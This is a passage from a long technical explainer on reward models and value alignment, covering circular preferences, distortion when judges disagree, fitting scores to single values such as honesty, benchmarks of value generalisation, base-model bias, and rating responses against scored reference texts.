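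Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. They constructed these from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50 and 63 per cent correctly. Any strict ranking of three responses gets at least one comparison in a circle wrong, so no reward model could have scored above 67 per cent when tested on all three. The experiment confirms that the General Preference Model can represent circular preferences, but the circles were artificial, so it provides little evidence of how often real judges have such preferences.

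On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the new model scored 82.3 per cent against 74.9 for Bradley–Terry when both started from a language model with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9 and 90.6. The extra coordinates may have helped the network learn. Circles can't explain either gain, because RewardBench compares only one pair of responses per prompt and a circle needs three responses.

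Two studies from 2026 built on the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. Suppose a fourth response is better than all three in the circle. In two dimensions, its vector would need A, B and C to lie less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it, but three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart can't fit into half a turn. More dimensions help with a given circle, though for any fixed number some circle leaves no room for an overall winner. Their hybrid therefore adds an ordinary score to the circular part:

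$$s(y\succ y')=r(y)-r(y')+v^\top W v'$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. A large enough $r$ puts a response above any circle.

The practical gain was small. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor published in 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 per cent with both Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model, and 71.0 per cent with the hybrid. Removing parts of a slightly larger hybrid sometimes raised its average by up to 0.6 points, so the hybrid's 0.9-point lead is not much larger than the effect of minor design choices.

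*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from using the model to train a chatbot. The method rescaled the scores from each plane to the same spread before adding them, so that no single plane could dominate the total. A controller also reduced the weight of any plane that began to do so. The trained chatbot won 56.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length, against 41.9 per cent for one trained in the same way with a Bradley–Terry reward.

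Circular preferences are unlikely to explain this result either. One plane is enough to represent a circle, but with one plane the chatbot's win rate was only 44.2 per cent. The rate jumped with three planes, which suggests that scoring several qualities separately helped. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, and the study used a single base model. Zhang and colleagues' own training method adds the planes together first. By its final round, it had produced longer answers and lower length-corrected win rates than Bradley–Terry, with 39.0 against 40.4 per cent for the larger reward model.

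### Disagreement between people

Judges can disagree with one another even when each has consistent preferences. A reward model fits one set of scores to all their judgements, and its training data usually don't show who disagrees with whom.

Suppose one group of judges is indifferent between responses A and B and chooses at random, while in a second group half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. If each judge makes one comparison, both groups produce a 50–50 split and the model gives A and B equal scores. Yet either response would suit everyone in the first group and disappoint half of the second. Collecting more comparisons from new judges would only measure the 50 per cent more precisely.

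Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. In their model, each user $i$ has a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response $y$, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$, a personal Bradley–Terry model. A higher $\beta$ means that users more reliably choose the response that is better for them. At $\beta=5$, a user with utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better response 99 per cent of the time. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

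An example at $\beta=5$ shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, and the other 80 per cent get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The first group chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time, and the second chooses it 37.8 per cent of the time. Overall, A wins $0.2\times0.993+0.8\times0.378\approx0.50$ of the comparisons. A and B look tied in the data, but A's average utility is 0.20, two and a half times B's 0.08. The probability curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so a strong preference adds far fewer wins than its strength would justify.

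With many responses like B and one like A, every comparison looks like a coin toss, and no method can pick out A. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once the number of responses is large. This is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.53 at $\beta=5$. Choosing the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score can do worse, though never worse than the square of the bound, or 6.4 at $\beta=5$.

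That limit on the damage disappears when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, a restriction that developers usually impose to keep training stable. Gölz and colleagues prove it with three responses, which the following numbers illustrate, again at $\beta=5$:

| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users | Average utility | Share of wins against Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
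| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose almost every comparison in the data involves Z, and the policy's starting point almost never produces Z. The reward model learns about X and Y mainly from how often each beats Z. Y does so slightly more often, so the model scores Y above X. Since the policy can't move far enough to produce Z, training shifts it towards Y, whose average utility is less than a sixth of X's. In direct comparisons, 71 per cent of users would prefer X to Y, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to change the scores. The worst case grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly rather than independently.

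*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy, instead of fitting a score. In the example it would choose X. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the bound in the formula above, for any population and any way the developer samples the pairs, so no method can guarantee lower distortion when each user provides one comparison.

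These worst cases use populations chosen to make each method fail, so they don't show how far existing reward models fall short. They also assume that one user's utility of 1 is worth as much as another's, which nobody can check from people's choices. But the same dependence on which pairs people see reversed B and C in the table of fits, and it also affects rankings of whole models. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes between anonymous chatbots, fits a Bradley–Terry model to those votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

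### Rankings and personal scores

Asking each judge to rank three or more responses provides some information that single comparisons don't. If half of the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. With the full rankings, the two cases can be distinguished, because in the first only two of the six orders appear and B is always in the middle.

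In their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a proof that pairwise preferences can't identify the types of judge and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. This seems to hold only if the comparisons can't be traced to individual judges. Gölz and colleagues note that several comparisons by the same person carry information about that person, which an elaborate method might use. A ranking is a convenient way to collect several comparisons from one judge at once.

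The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. If $y_1$ is ranked first and $y_k$ last,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_k\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the first worked example, the exponentials of the scores for A, B and C are 4.5, 1.5 and 1. The probability that a judge ranks them A, B, C is $\frac{4.5}{7}\times\frac{1.5}{2.5}\approx0.39$, and the probability of the reverse order is $\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1.5}{6}\approx0.04$.

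A single Plackett–Luce model does not separate the types of judge, because it assumes one set of scores for everyone. For the judges who are split between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, it would give A and C equal scores. To separate the types, a developer would have to fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, with a set of scores for each type and an estimate of how common that type is.

Another remedy is to let the score depend on the person. The value systems of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, with their separate weights for each person $j$, suggest one form:

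$$P_j(y\succ y')=\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i^{\,j}\,\big[\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(y)-\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(y')\big]\right)$$

A judge with a high weight on honesty would tend to choose A, and one with a high weight on care would tend to choose B. Blair and colleagues' projection is also specific to each person. Both approaches need either a record of who made each choice or a text in the person's own words, and ordinary preference data include neither.

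The developer also has to decide whether a stated value should depend on each user's preferences. Personal scores predict what each user would choose, but the developer may want a value such as honesty to apply to every user. If so, a flattering answer should not get a higher honesty score because the user prefers flattery. Personal scores are more useful for values that refer to the user's wishes, as autonomy often does.

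### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

Developers test a reward model on comparisons kept out of training, counting how often it gives the preferred response the higher score. Pukdee and colleagues show how much the result depends on the match between training and test data. They trained a simple scoring layer separately on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested each version on UltraFeedback. The version trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2 per cent of the time. Versions trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets that emphasise safety, were right 74.0 and 74.8 per cent of the time. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

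Accuracy also varies widely by subject. On most of RewardBench 2, a model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Huang, Li and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, trained on about 80,000 comparisons, was right 92.7 per cent of the time on safety, 64.6 per cent on factual accuracy and 34.4 per cent on following precise instructions. Its average of 70.1 per cent would be a poor guide to how well it scores any one value.

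A preference model's score on one benchmark can be a poor predictor of its score on another. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 per cent on the original RewardBench, some of whose test data had leaked into training sets. It scored 56.6 per cent on the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The best of the models compared on that part, a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters, scored 68.3 per cent.

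Such figures are easier to interpret alongside the rate at which human judges agree. In the worked example, where judges split 75–25, 60–40 and 55–45, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single judge 63 per cent of the time on average. Two judges picked at random would agree 55 per cent of the time. A model can therefore predict judges better than they predict one another and still be far from 100 per cent accurate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that judges agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time and that the reward models predicted the choices of new judges about 70 per cent of the time. With agreement at that level, much of the remaining error may be disagreement between people, which a model can reduce only if its input identifies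 the judge.

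## Fitting one score per value, and testing what it learned

Ordinary comparisons don't record who chose or why. Someone who picks Response A (tell the parent everything at once) may care about honesty, but they may also like its length or confident tone, or be used to answers of that kind. A reward model fitted to such choices learns whatever mix of these factors best predicts the choices. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a response follows any one stated value.

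### Preferences and values

Part of the objection is philosophical. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences fail to capture what values mean to the people who hold them, and that a single utility scale assumes people can always trade one value off against another. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

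*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are things a person simply wants, and second-order desires, which are things they want to want. A user may enjoy flattery but wish they preferred criticism, and a record of their choices would show only the taste for flattery. Crowdworkers who read definitions of both kinds could usually tell them apart. On a scale from −2 (deep value) to 2 (shallow preference), they rated pairs of values −0.98 on average and pairs of style features, such as formal and informal address, 0.34. About 70 per cent of the ratings that were not at the midpoint fell on the expected side.

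Preferences can still be evidence of values, because people who value honesty probably choose honest responses more often. A developer can more easily separate the evidence for each value by asking "Which response is more honest?" instead of "Which response is better?" If each value has its own score, nobody has to weigh honesty against care until someone combines the scores. The narrower question still leaves open what honesty means.

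### Labelling comparisons by value

Asking people about dozens of values for hundreds of thousands of response pairs would cost too much, so researchers usually ask a judge model. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. For each pair and principle $c$, the judge model outputs $+1$ if one response follows the principle better, $-1$ if the other does, and 0 if neither clearly does. They argue that a specific principle, such as not helping with illegal activity, leaves less to the judge's discretion than an abstract question about which response is safer.

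Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to the test portions of PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with GPT-4o as the judge. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In the rest, the principles either all favoured the same response, leaving aside any that favoured neither, or none favoured either response. Where the principles agreed on a response, the researchers counted how often the recorded choice went against them. Someone choosing at random would go against them half the time.

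| Who chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models fine-tuned on those choices (two models) | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The first row supports the objection to overall preferences, since on HH-RLHF nearly three in ten choices went against every principle that applied. Some of these choices were probably careless. A fitted model averages out random mistakes, which may be why the reward models contradict the principles less often than the people do. But the reward models still contradict them in more than a fifth of cases on HH-RLHF, so much of the disagreement follows a pattern. People may have been responding to something outside the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misread the principles in a consistent way.

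The table can't separate these explanations, because GPT-4o's own near-perfect score shows only that it agrees with itself. The comparison between people and language models is also uneven, because the models could decline to choose and Buyl and colleagues excluded the pairs on which a model declined. They acknowledge that many principles are too vague for any judge to apply without discretion.

Liu and colleagues used this method to build the preference data for their experiments on side effects. They asked Qwen-3.6-27B which of two responses better followed a principle of the form "The AI should prioritize …", and it could answer A, B or NA. Instead of taking only the answer, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option, and kept a pair for value $V$ if

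$$|p_V(\text{A})-p_V(\text{B})|\ge 0.5$$

In an invented example, the judge model compares Responses A and B (wait, and answer gently if asked) for honesty and gives probabilities of 0.80 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.15 for neither. The difference between A and B is 0.75, so the pair goes into the honesty data. For the user's autonomy, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. The difference is only 0.05, so the pair gives a scorer no information about that value.

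The researchers labelled 334,610 pairs from six public datasets in this way, and 275,377 of them (82 per cent) passed the threshold for at least one of the 66 values. The share is high partly because every pair had 66 chances to pass. If the judge wrongly passed an irrelevant pair only 2 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, 74 per cent of irrelevant pairs would still pass for at least one value. One sample pair shows how subtle the judgements can be. The prompt asks whether Darwin or Shakespeare is a music artist, and both responses explain that neither was. The judge has to decide which response better avoids being technically true but misleading, and a careful reader might well answer NA.

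Even so, 17 of the 66 values had fewer than the 4,000 pairs each needed. Liu and colleagues assigned each pair to at most one value, using a program that favoured the value on which the two responses differed most clearly. More than the 264,000 pairs needed for all 66 values had passed, so the shortage came from the pairs being spread unevenly across values. A lower quota would have covered more values with less data for each. A developer who needs one of those 17 values will probably have to write new pairs for it.

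Liu and colleagues trained policies on these pairs, but a developer could use the same pairs to fit a reward model for a single value, with the Bradley–Terry loss. A policy trained on them with DPO already implies such a score. If $\pi_0$ is the model before training on value $v$ and $\pi_v$ is the model afterwards, the score is

$$r_v(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_v(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the policy to its starting point, and $c(x)$ is an unknown constant for each prompt. The score is high for responses that training on the value made more likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues used in training, a response that became three times as likely gains $0.1\ln 3\approx0.11$. Liu and colleagues did not test their 49 trained models as scorers.

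### Learning the weights from choices

Labels for single values do not show how much each value matters to the people who chose. Buyl and colleagues estimate this from the pairs in which two principles conflict. They measure the share of these pairs in which people side with principle $c$ against principle $c'$, and fit a weight $w_c$ to each principle so that $\sigma(w_c-w_{c'})$ is as close as possible to that share. Chess players are rated from their wins and losses in much the same way. If honesty and care conflict in 200 pairs and people side with honesty in 150 of them, honesty's weight is higher than care's by $\ln 3\approx1.10$. These weights depend only on how often people side with a value, so a response that is slightly more honest counts as much as one that is far more honest.

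Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take degree into account. Their method first learns an alignment function for each value, then learns the weights that one agent gives the values. For the alignment functions, it needs comparisons that record how far apart two items are on a value. Each comparison of $e$ with $e'$ has a number $y$ between 0 and 1:

$$y=\frac{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(e)}{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(e)+\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(e')}$$

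This is the Bradley–Terry formula, except that $y$ measures the size of the difference rather than the share of judges who prefer $e$. A neural network learns scores that reproduce each recorded $y$. Knowing only which item won would not be enough, because many sets of scores put the items in the same order but can produce different rankings when added to scores for other values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the data perfectly and a chain of comparisons connects all the items, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. Any weighted sum of the learned scores then ranks those items correctly.

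People can't state $y$ directly, so the paper suggests approximating it from ratings. If someone rates the honesty of A at 4 and of B at 2, then $y=e^4/(e^4+e^2)\approx0.88$. The unit is then one point on the rating scale, but honesty and care still have no common unit, because a point for one may not equal a point for the other.

The method infers the weights from an agent's behavior. It starts with a guess, simulates an agent with those weights, and compares how often the simulated and observed agents take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights until the frequencies match. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on simulated agents whose weights they had set.

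| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | A burning high-rise, with 1,200 possible states | Part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments |
| Values | Professionalism, and proximity (saving lives even at great risk) | Sustainability, comfort and efficiency |
| Comparisons for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly by the learned alignment functions, over a range of weights | 98.7 to 99.5% | 100% |
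| Largest error in a recovered weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

In Roadworld, the method reproduced every agent's routes but not always its weights. One agent gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method recovered 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The researchers explain that fast roads also use less fuel, so sustainability and efficiency tend to favour the same roads, and several sets of weights fit the same behaviour. The example with two car routes is similarly ambiguous, because a driver who always takes the motorway could give efficiency any weight from zero up to 8/11.

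The same thing could easily happen with language models. If the more honest response in most pairs is also the more caring one, no amount of such data will show which value people were following. Only pairs in which the two values conflict, such as A and B, can show this.

These results come from favourable conditions. The agents actually followed a weighted sum of the values, and the researchers calculated each $y$ from the true alignments. To recover the weights, they gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy, whereas a real application would have only a sample of its behaviour. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would recover the values of people, who may follow no fixed weights.

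### When a value and a surface feature coincide

Values can also correlate with features unrelated to them. If the honest responses in the training data are usually formal, a scorer can predict most choices from formality alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark to find out what language models infer from choices like these.

Each test concerns a fictional user who chooses between AI tools. The examples always pair a value with a surface feature, and the test question separates them.

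| | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples (the user always picks the first option) | Avoids harm, formal language | Is just, informal language |
| Test question | Avoids harm, informal language | Is just, formal language |

The model has to predict which option the user would pick in the test question. The *deep value generalization rate* (DVGR) is the share of the $K$ test questions in which the model predicts the option that has the user's preferred value, $v_1$, and the surface feature the user had been rejecting, $s_2$:

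$$\text{DVGR}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}_i=(v_1,s_2)\big]$$

The rate is 1 for a model that always follows the value, 0 for one that always follows the surface feature, and about 0.5 for one that picks at random.

The values were six of Ross's duties and five of Schwartz's basic values. GPT-4o proposed 38 surface features, crowdworkers rated how shallow, neutral and widely applicable each one was, and the researchers kept the best 20. They set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance, and drew 50 combinations of values and features for each field. Each model answered 12,000 questions and saw 5, 20 or 40 examples before each one. One legal example offers a choice between a tool that adapts to its users and avoids harming people and a tool that never changes its methods and corrects its past errors.

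The researchers tested nine models and collected 104,725 usable answers. The overall rate was 0.30, and every model was significantly below 0.5.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the underlying value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 |
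| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Larger models did slightly worse. In five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the smaller one had the higher rate three times, and the two rates differed by 0.07 on average. Adding examples barely changed the rate, which stayed between 0.30 and 0.31. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

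The rate varied more between values. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, while fidelity and self-improvement had the lowest rates. Fidelity's low rate is discouraging for anyone who wants to score honesty, since Ross counted truthfulness under fidelity.

A low rate on the ordinary prompt may not be a mistake, because the value and the surface feature predict the examples equally well, and some people do choose tools for their style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and they describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. The second column is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the instruction removes the ambiguity, yet most of the rates hardly change. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from the choices.

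People also did well at that easier task, predicting the intended choice 91 per cent of the time when told which value a user preferred. But nobody asked them to infer the value from the examples, as the models had to, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30.

The benchmark also covers none of the current leading models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It includes no Claude model and nothing newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. And it tests what a language model infers from examples in its prompt, whereas training a fitted scorer changes its weights.

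A simple calculation suggests that fitted scorers have the same problem. Suppose a scorer adds up two features of a response, honesty and formality, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. In every training pair, the preferred response is higher by 1 on honesty and by 2 on formality, because formality shows up more strongly in the network's activations. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature, so formality's weight grows twice as fast. Each feature adds its weight times its difference to the score gap, so formality contributes four times as much as honesty. If one response in a test pair is more honest and the other is more formal, by the same amounts as in training, the more formal response scores higher.

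The scorer would be right about every training pair, and about every new pair in which honesty and formality still go together. Only pairs in which the honest response is the informal one would reveal the problem. Adding such pairs to the training data would also help correct it, because formality would no longer predict the choice.

### What a scorer inherits from its base model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and its fitted scores depend on the choice of that base model as well as on the training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows this using *exhaustive token search*, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The ranking shows which one-word answers the model rewards most and least.

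In earlier work with this method, Christian and others compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama, Meta's family, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

The 2026 study compares ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For this comparison, the researchers scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One, the Big Two, lists words for *agency* (achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "skills") and *communion* (relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends"). The other lists words for each of the moral foundations.

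Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing". The pattern reversed for "the worst thing", as expected if the models differ in what they treat as good. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In a search of the whole vocabulary, the top ten answers for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. Those for Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

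The results for the moral foundations are less clear. Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity, and Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, but only care showed the expected reversal. For loyalty, sanctity and authority, the same family ranked the words higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This may simply mean that its models score those words higher in general.

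The ten models differ in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

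With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and 100,000 comparisons did not make it match the others. Two models from other researchers still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its bias.

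The language models themselves show the same difference. Gemma gives higher probabilities to communion words and Llama to agency words, even in the versions trained only to predict text. The reward models therefore probably inherit the difference from their base models.

One-word answers may exaggerate the effect. Preference data consist mostly of full responses, so training on them does little to change how a reward model scores a single word, and the base model has more influence on that score. Christian and colleagues note that the earlier work found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but those are still far shorter than a chatbot's advice about a diagnosis.

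Even so, the choice of base model could also affect scores fitted separately to each value. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 pairs per value, about 4 per cent of the data it took to close the gap between Gemma and Llama. Care resembles communion, and autonomy resembles agency, so an autonomy score built on Llama might favour different responses from one built on Gemma, even with identical training pairs. Nobody has yet measured this for scores fitted to one value.

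### Four tests for a fitted value score

A developer who has fitted an honesty score can test it for each of these problems before relying on it.

**Swapped wording.** The developer has a language model turn the test responses into hard triplets, as Blair and colleagues did with participants' opinions. The score should stay almost the same when only the wording changes and move clearly when the advice is reversed. People check the rewrites, because reversing the advice may not always change how honest the response is.

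**Swapped surface features.** The developer writes pairs in which the more honest response is shorter, less formal or less confident than the other, and counts how often the more honest response gets the higher score. This applies the deep value generalization rate to a scorer. The main objection to the original benchmark was that nobody could know whether the user cared about the value or the style. That objection doesn't apply here because the developer has stated the value, so a scorer that follows the style is wrong. Each feature needs its own set of pairs, because a scorer might ignore formality and still reward length.

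To test how much the score depends on the base model, the developer fits it again on a different family of models, with the same pairs and settings, and measures how often the two versions rank pairs of new responses differently. Two training runs on the same base model will also disagree somewhat, so the developer should measure that first. If the versions disagree on 6 per cent of pairs when only the random starting point changes, and on 20 per cent when the base model changes, much of the score comes from the base model. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence that the score is right, since two models can share the same mistake.

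**Agreement with people asked about that value.** The test pairs need new judgements from people who have read the definition of honesty. Testing against labels from the judge model that produced the training data would only show that the scorer had learned to imitate that model. Several people should judge each pair, because how often they agree with each other is the natural standard for the scorer. Other people should judge the same pairs for care and for overall quality, for reasons the invented figures below illustrate.

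| Question put to people | Agreement with scorer 1 | Agreement with scorer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which response is more honest? | 76% | 78% |
| Which response is more caring? | 54% | 71% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61% | 84% |

Scorer 2 agrees slightly more often with people's judgements of honesty, but it agrees even more with their overall preferences, so it is probably measuring general quality. Scorer 1 is the better honesty score. The comparison is most informative when many of the pairs are like A and B, where honesty and care favour different responses. With 400 pairs, an agreement of 76 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 2-point gap in the first row could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps in the other two rows.

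## Measuring how strongly a response expresses a value

An honesty score fitted to comparisons can rank Response A (tell the parent everything at once) above Response B (wait, and answer gently if asked), but it has no fixed zero and doesn't measure how honest either response is. Researchers have used four methods to place a response on a scale with fixed points.

| Method | Input | Steps | Output |
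| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct rating | The response and a definition of the value | A judge model reads both and states a number | A rating, for example from −10 to 10 |
| Ranking against reference texts | The response, the definition and a collection of texts with fixed scores | A judge model ranks the response among a few reference texts, several times, and a program finds the score that best fits the rankings | A score from −10 to 10 |
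| Parsing | The response and a list of values | A language model breaks the response into short statements, a second model rates each one for relevance and direction, and a program averages the ratings | A score from −1 to 1, or none if no statement is relevant |
| Classification | The response and the name of the value | A trained classifier assigns a label | Supports, neutral or opposes |

### Direct rating

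Direct rating requires few calls to a judge model, because one call can cover many values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a piece of advice and the definitions of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, and the model returned a rating from 1 to 6 for each value.

The ratings depend heavily on which model gives them. Kim and colleagues had several language models score 10,000 texts per Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10, first by direct rating and then by ranking.

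| | Rating | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average variance of a text's scores across judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between a text's highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts whose score changes sign between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts supports the value more | 77.4% | 84.2% |

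With rating, almost half of the texts switch between supporting and opposing the value depending on the judge. Many of those texts are probably close to neutral, where a small change in score can flip the sign, but near-neutral texts can't be the only cause because the average gap is 7.1 on a 20-point scale.

The variances exaggerate the advantage of ranking. A method that gave every text a score of 0 would have no variance, so low variance is only useful if the scores also distinguish between texts. Ranking scores also combine many comparisons, while the ratings seem to be single judgements, and averaging several ratings would reduce their variance too. The last two rows are a fairer test because they compare both methods with human labels, and there ranking is better by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

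### A database of scored texts

Ranking works better because judges that disagree about numbers often agree about order. One judge may rate responses A and B 8 and 3 for honesty, and a stricter one may rate them 4 and −2, but both put A first. To turn a ranking into scores, a developer needs texts whose scores are already fixed.

Kim and colleagues built a database of such texts for 32 values, with up to 10,000 texts per value from the datasets they used to train HiVES. They paired each text with 30 others drawn at random from the same pool. Language models from five developers then chose the text in each pair that supported the value more strongly. If one text opposed the value and the other was unrelated to it, the models had to choose the unrelated one. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into scores.

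The researchers rescaled these scores. If $s_i$ is the fitted score of text $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the fitted scores for that value, the database score is

$$\hat s_i=10\cdot\frac{z_i}{\max_j|z_j|},\qquad z_i=\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The average text in the pool scores 0, and the most extreme text scores 10 or −10. For benevolence, rescuing people from concentration camps scores 8.5, and failing to help an old lady up scores −7.5. For justice, reporting a cheater in college scores 4.1.

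Seven language models then checked whether each score was plausible. If at least two flagged a score as implausible, human annotators confirmed or corrected it, and the final score was the average of theirs and the original.

The formula makes the scale relative to the pool. Zero means "neutral" only if supporting and opposing texts balance, which Kim and colleagues tried to ensure when they chose the texts. The unit depends on the single most extreme text. If that text lies four standard deviations from the mean, a text one standard deviation above the mean scores 2.5. Adding a text five standard deviations out lowers that score to about 2. The pools for honesty and care have different extremes, so rescaling doesn't give the two values a common unit.

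### Scoring a new response

The evaluator scores a response in five steps:

1. It divides the scale from −10 to 10 into five bands and draws one reference text from each.
2. The judge model, Gemma-3-27B, ranks the response and the five reference texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed.
3. The evaluator repeats the first two steps until it has three rankings.
4. Keeping the reference scores fixed, it finds the score for the response that makes the three rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model.
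5. It maps this estimate to the scale from −10 to 10, and limits it to the range of the reference texts that appeared in the rankings.

The simplest case has one reference text with a score of 1. Suppose the judge compares the response with it three times and prefers the response twice. The best estimate $u$ is the one that predicts a win two times in three:

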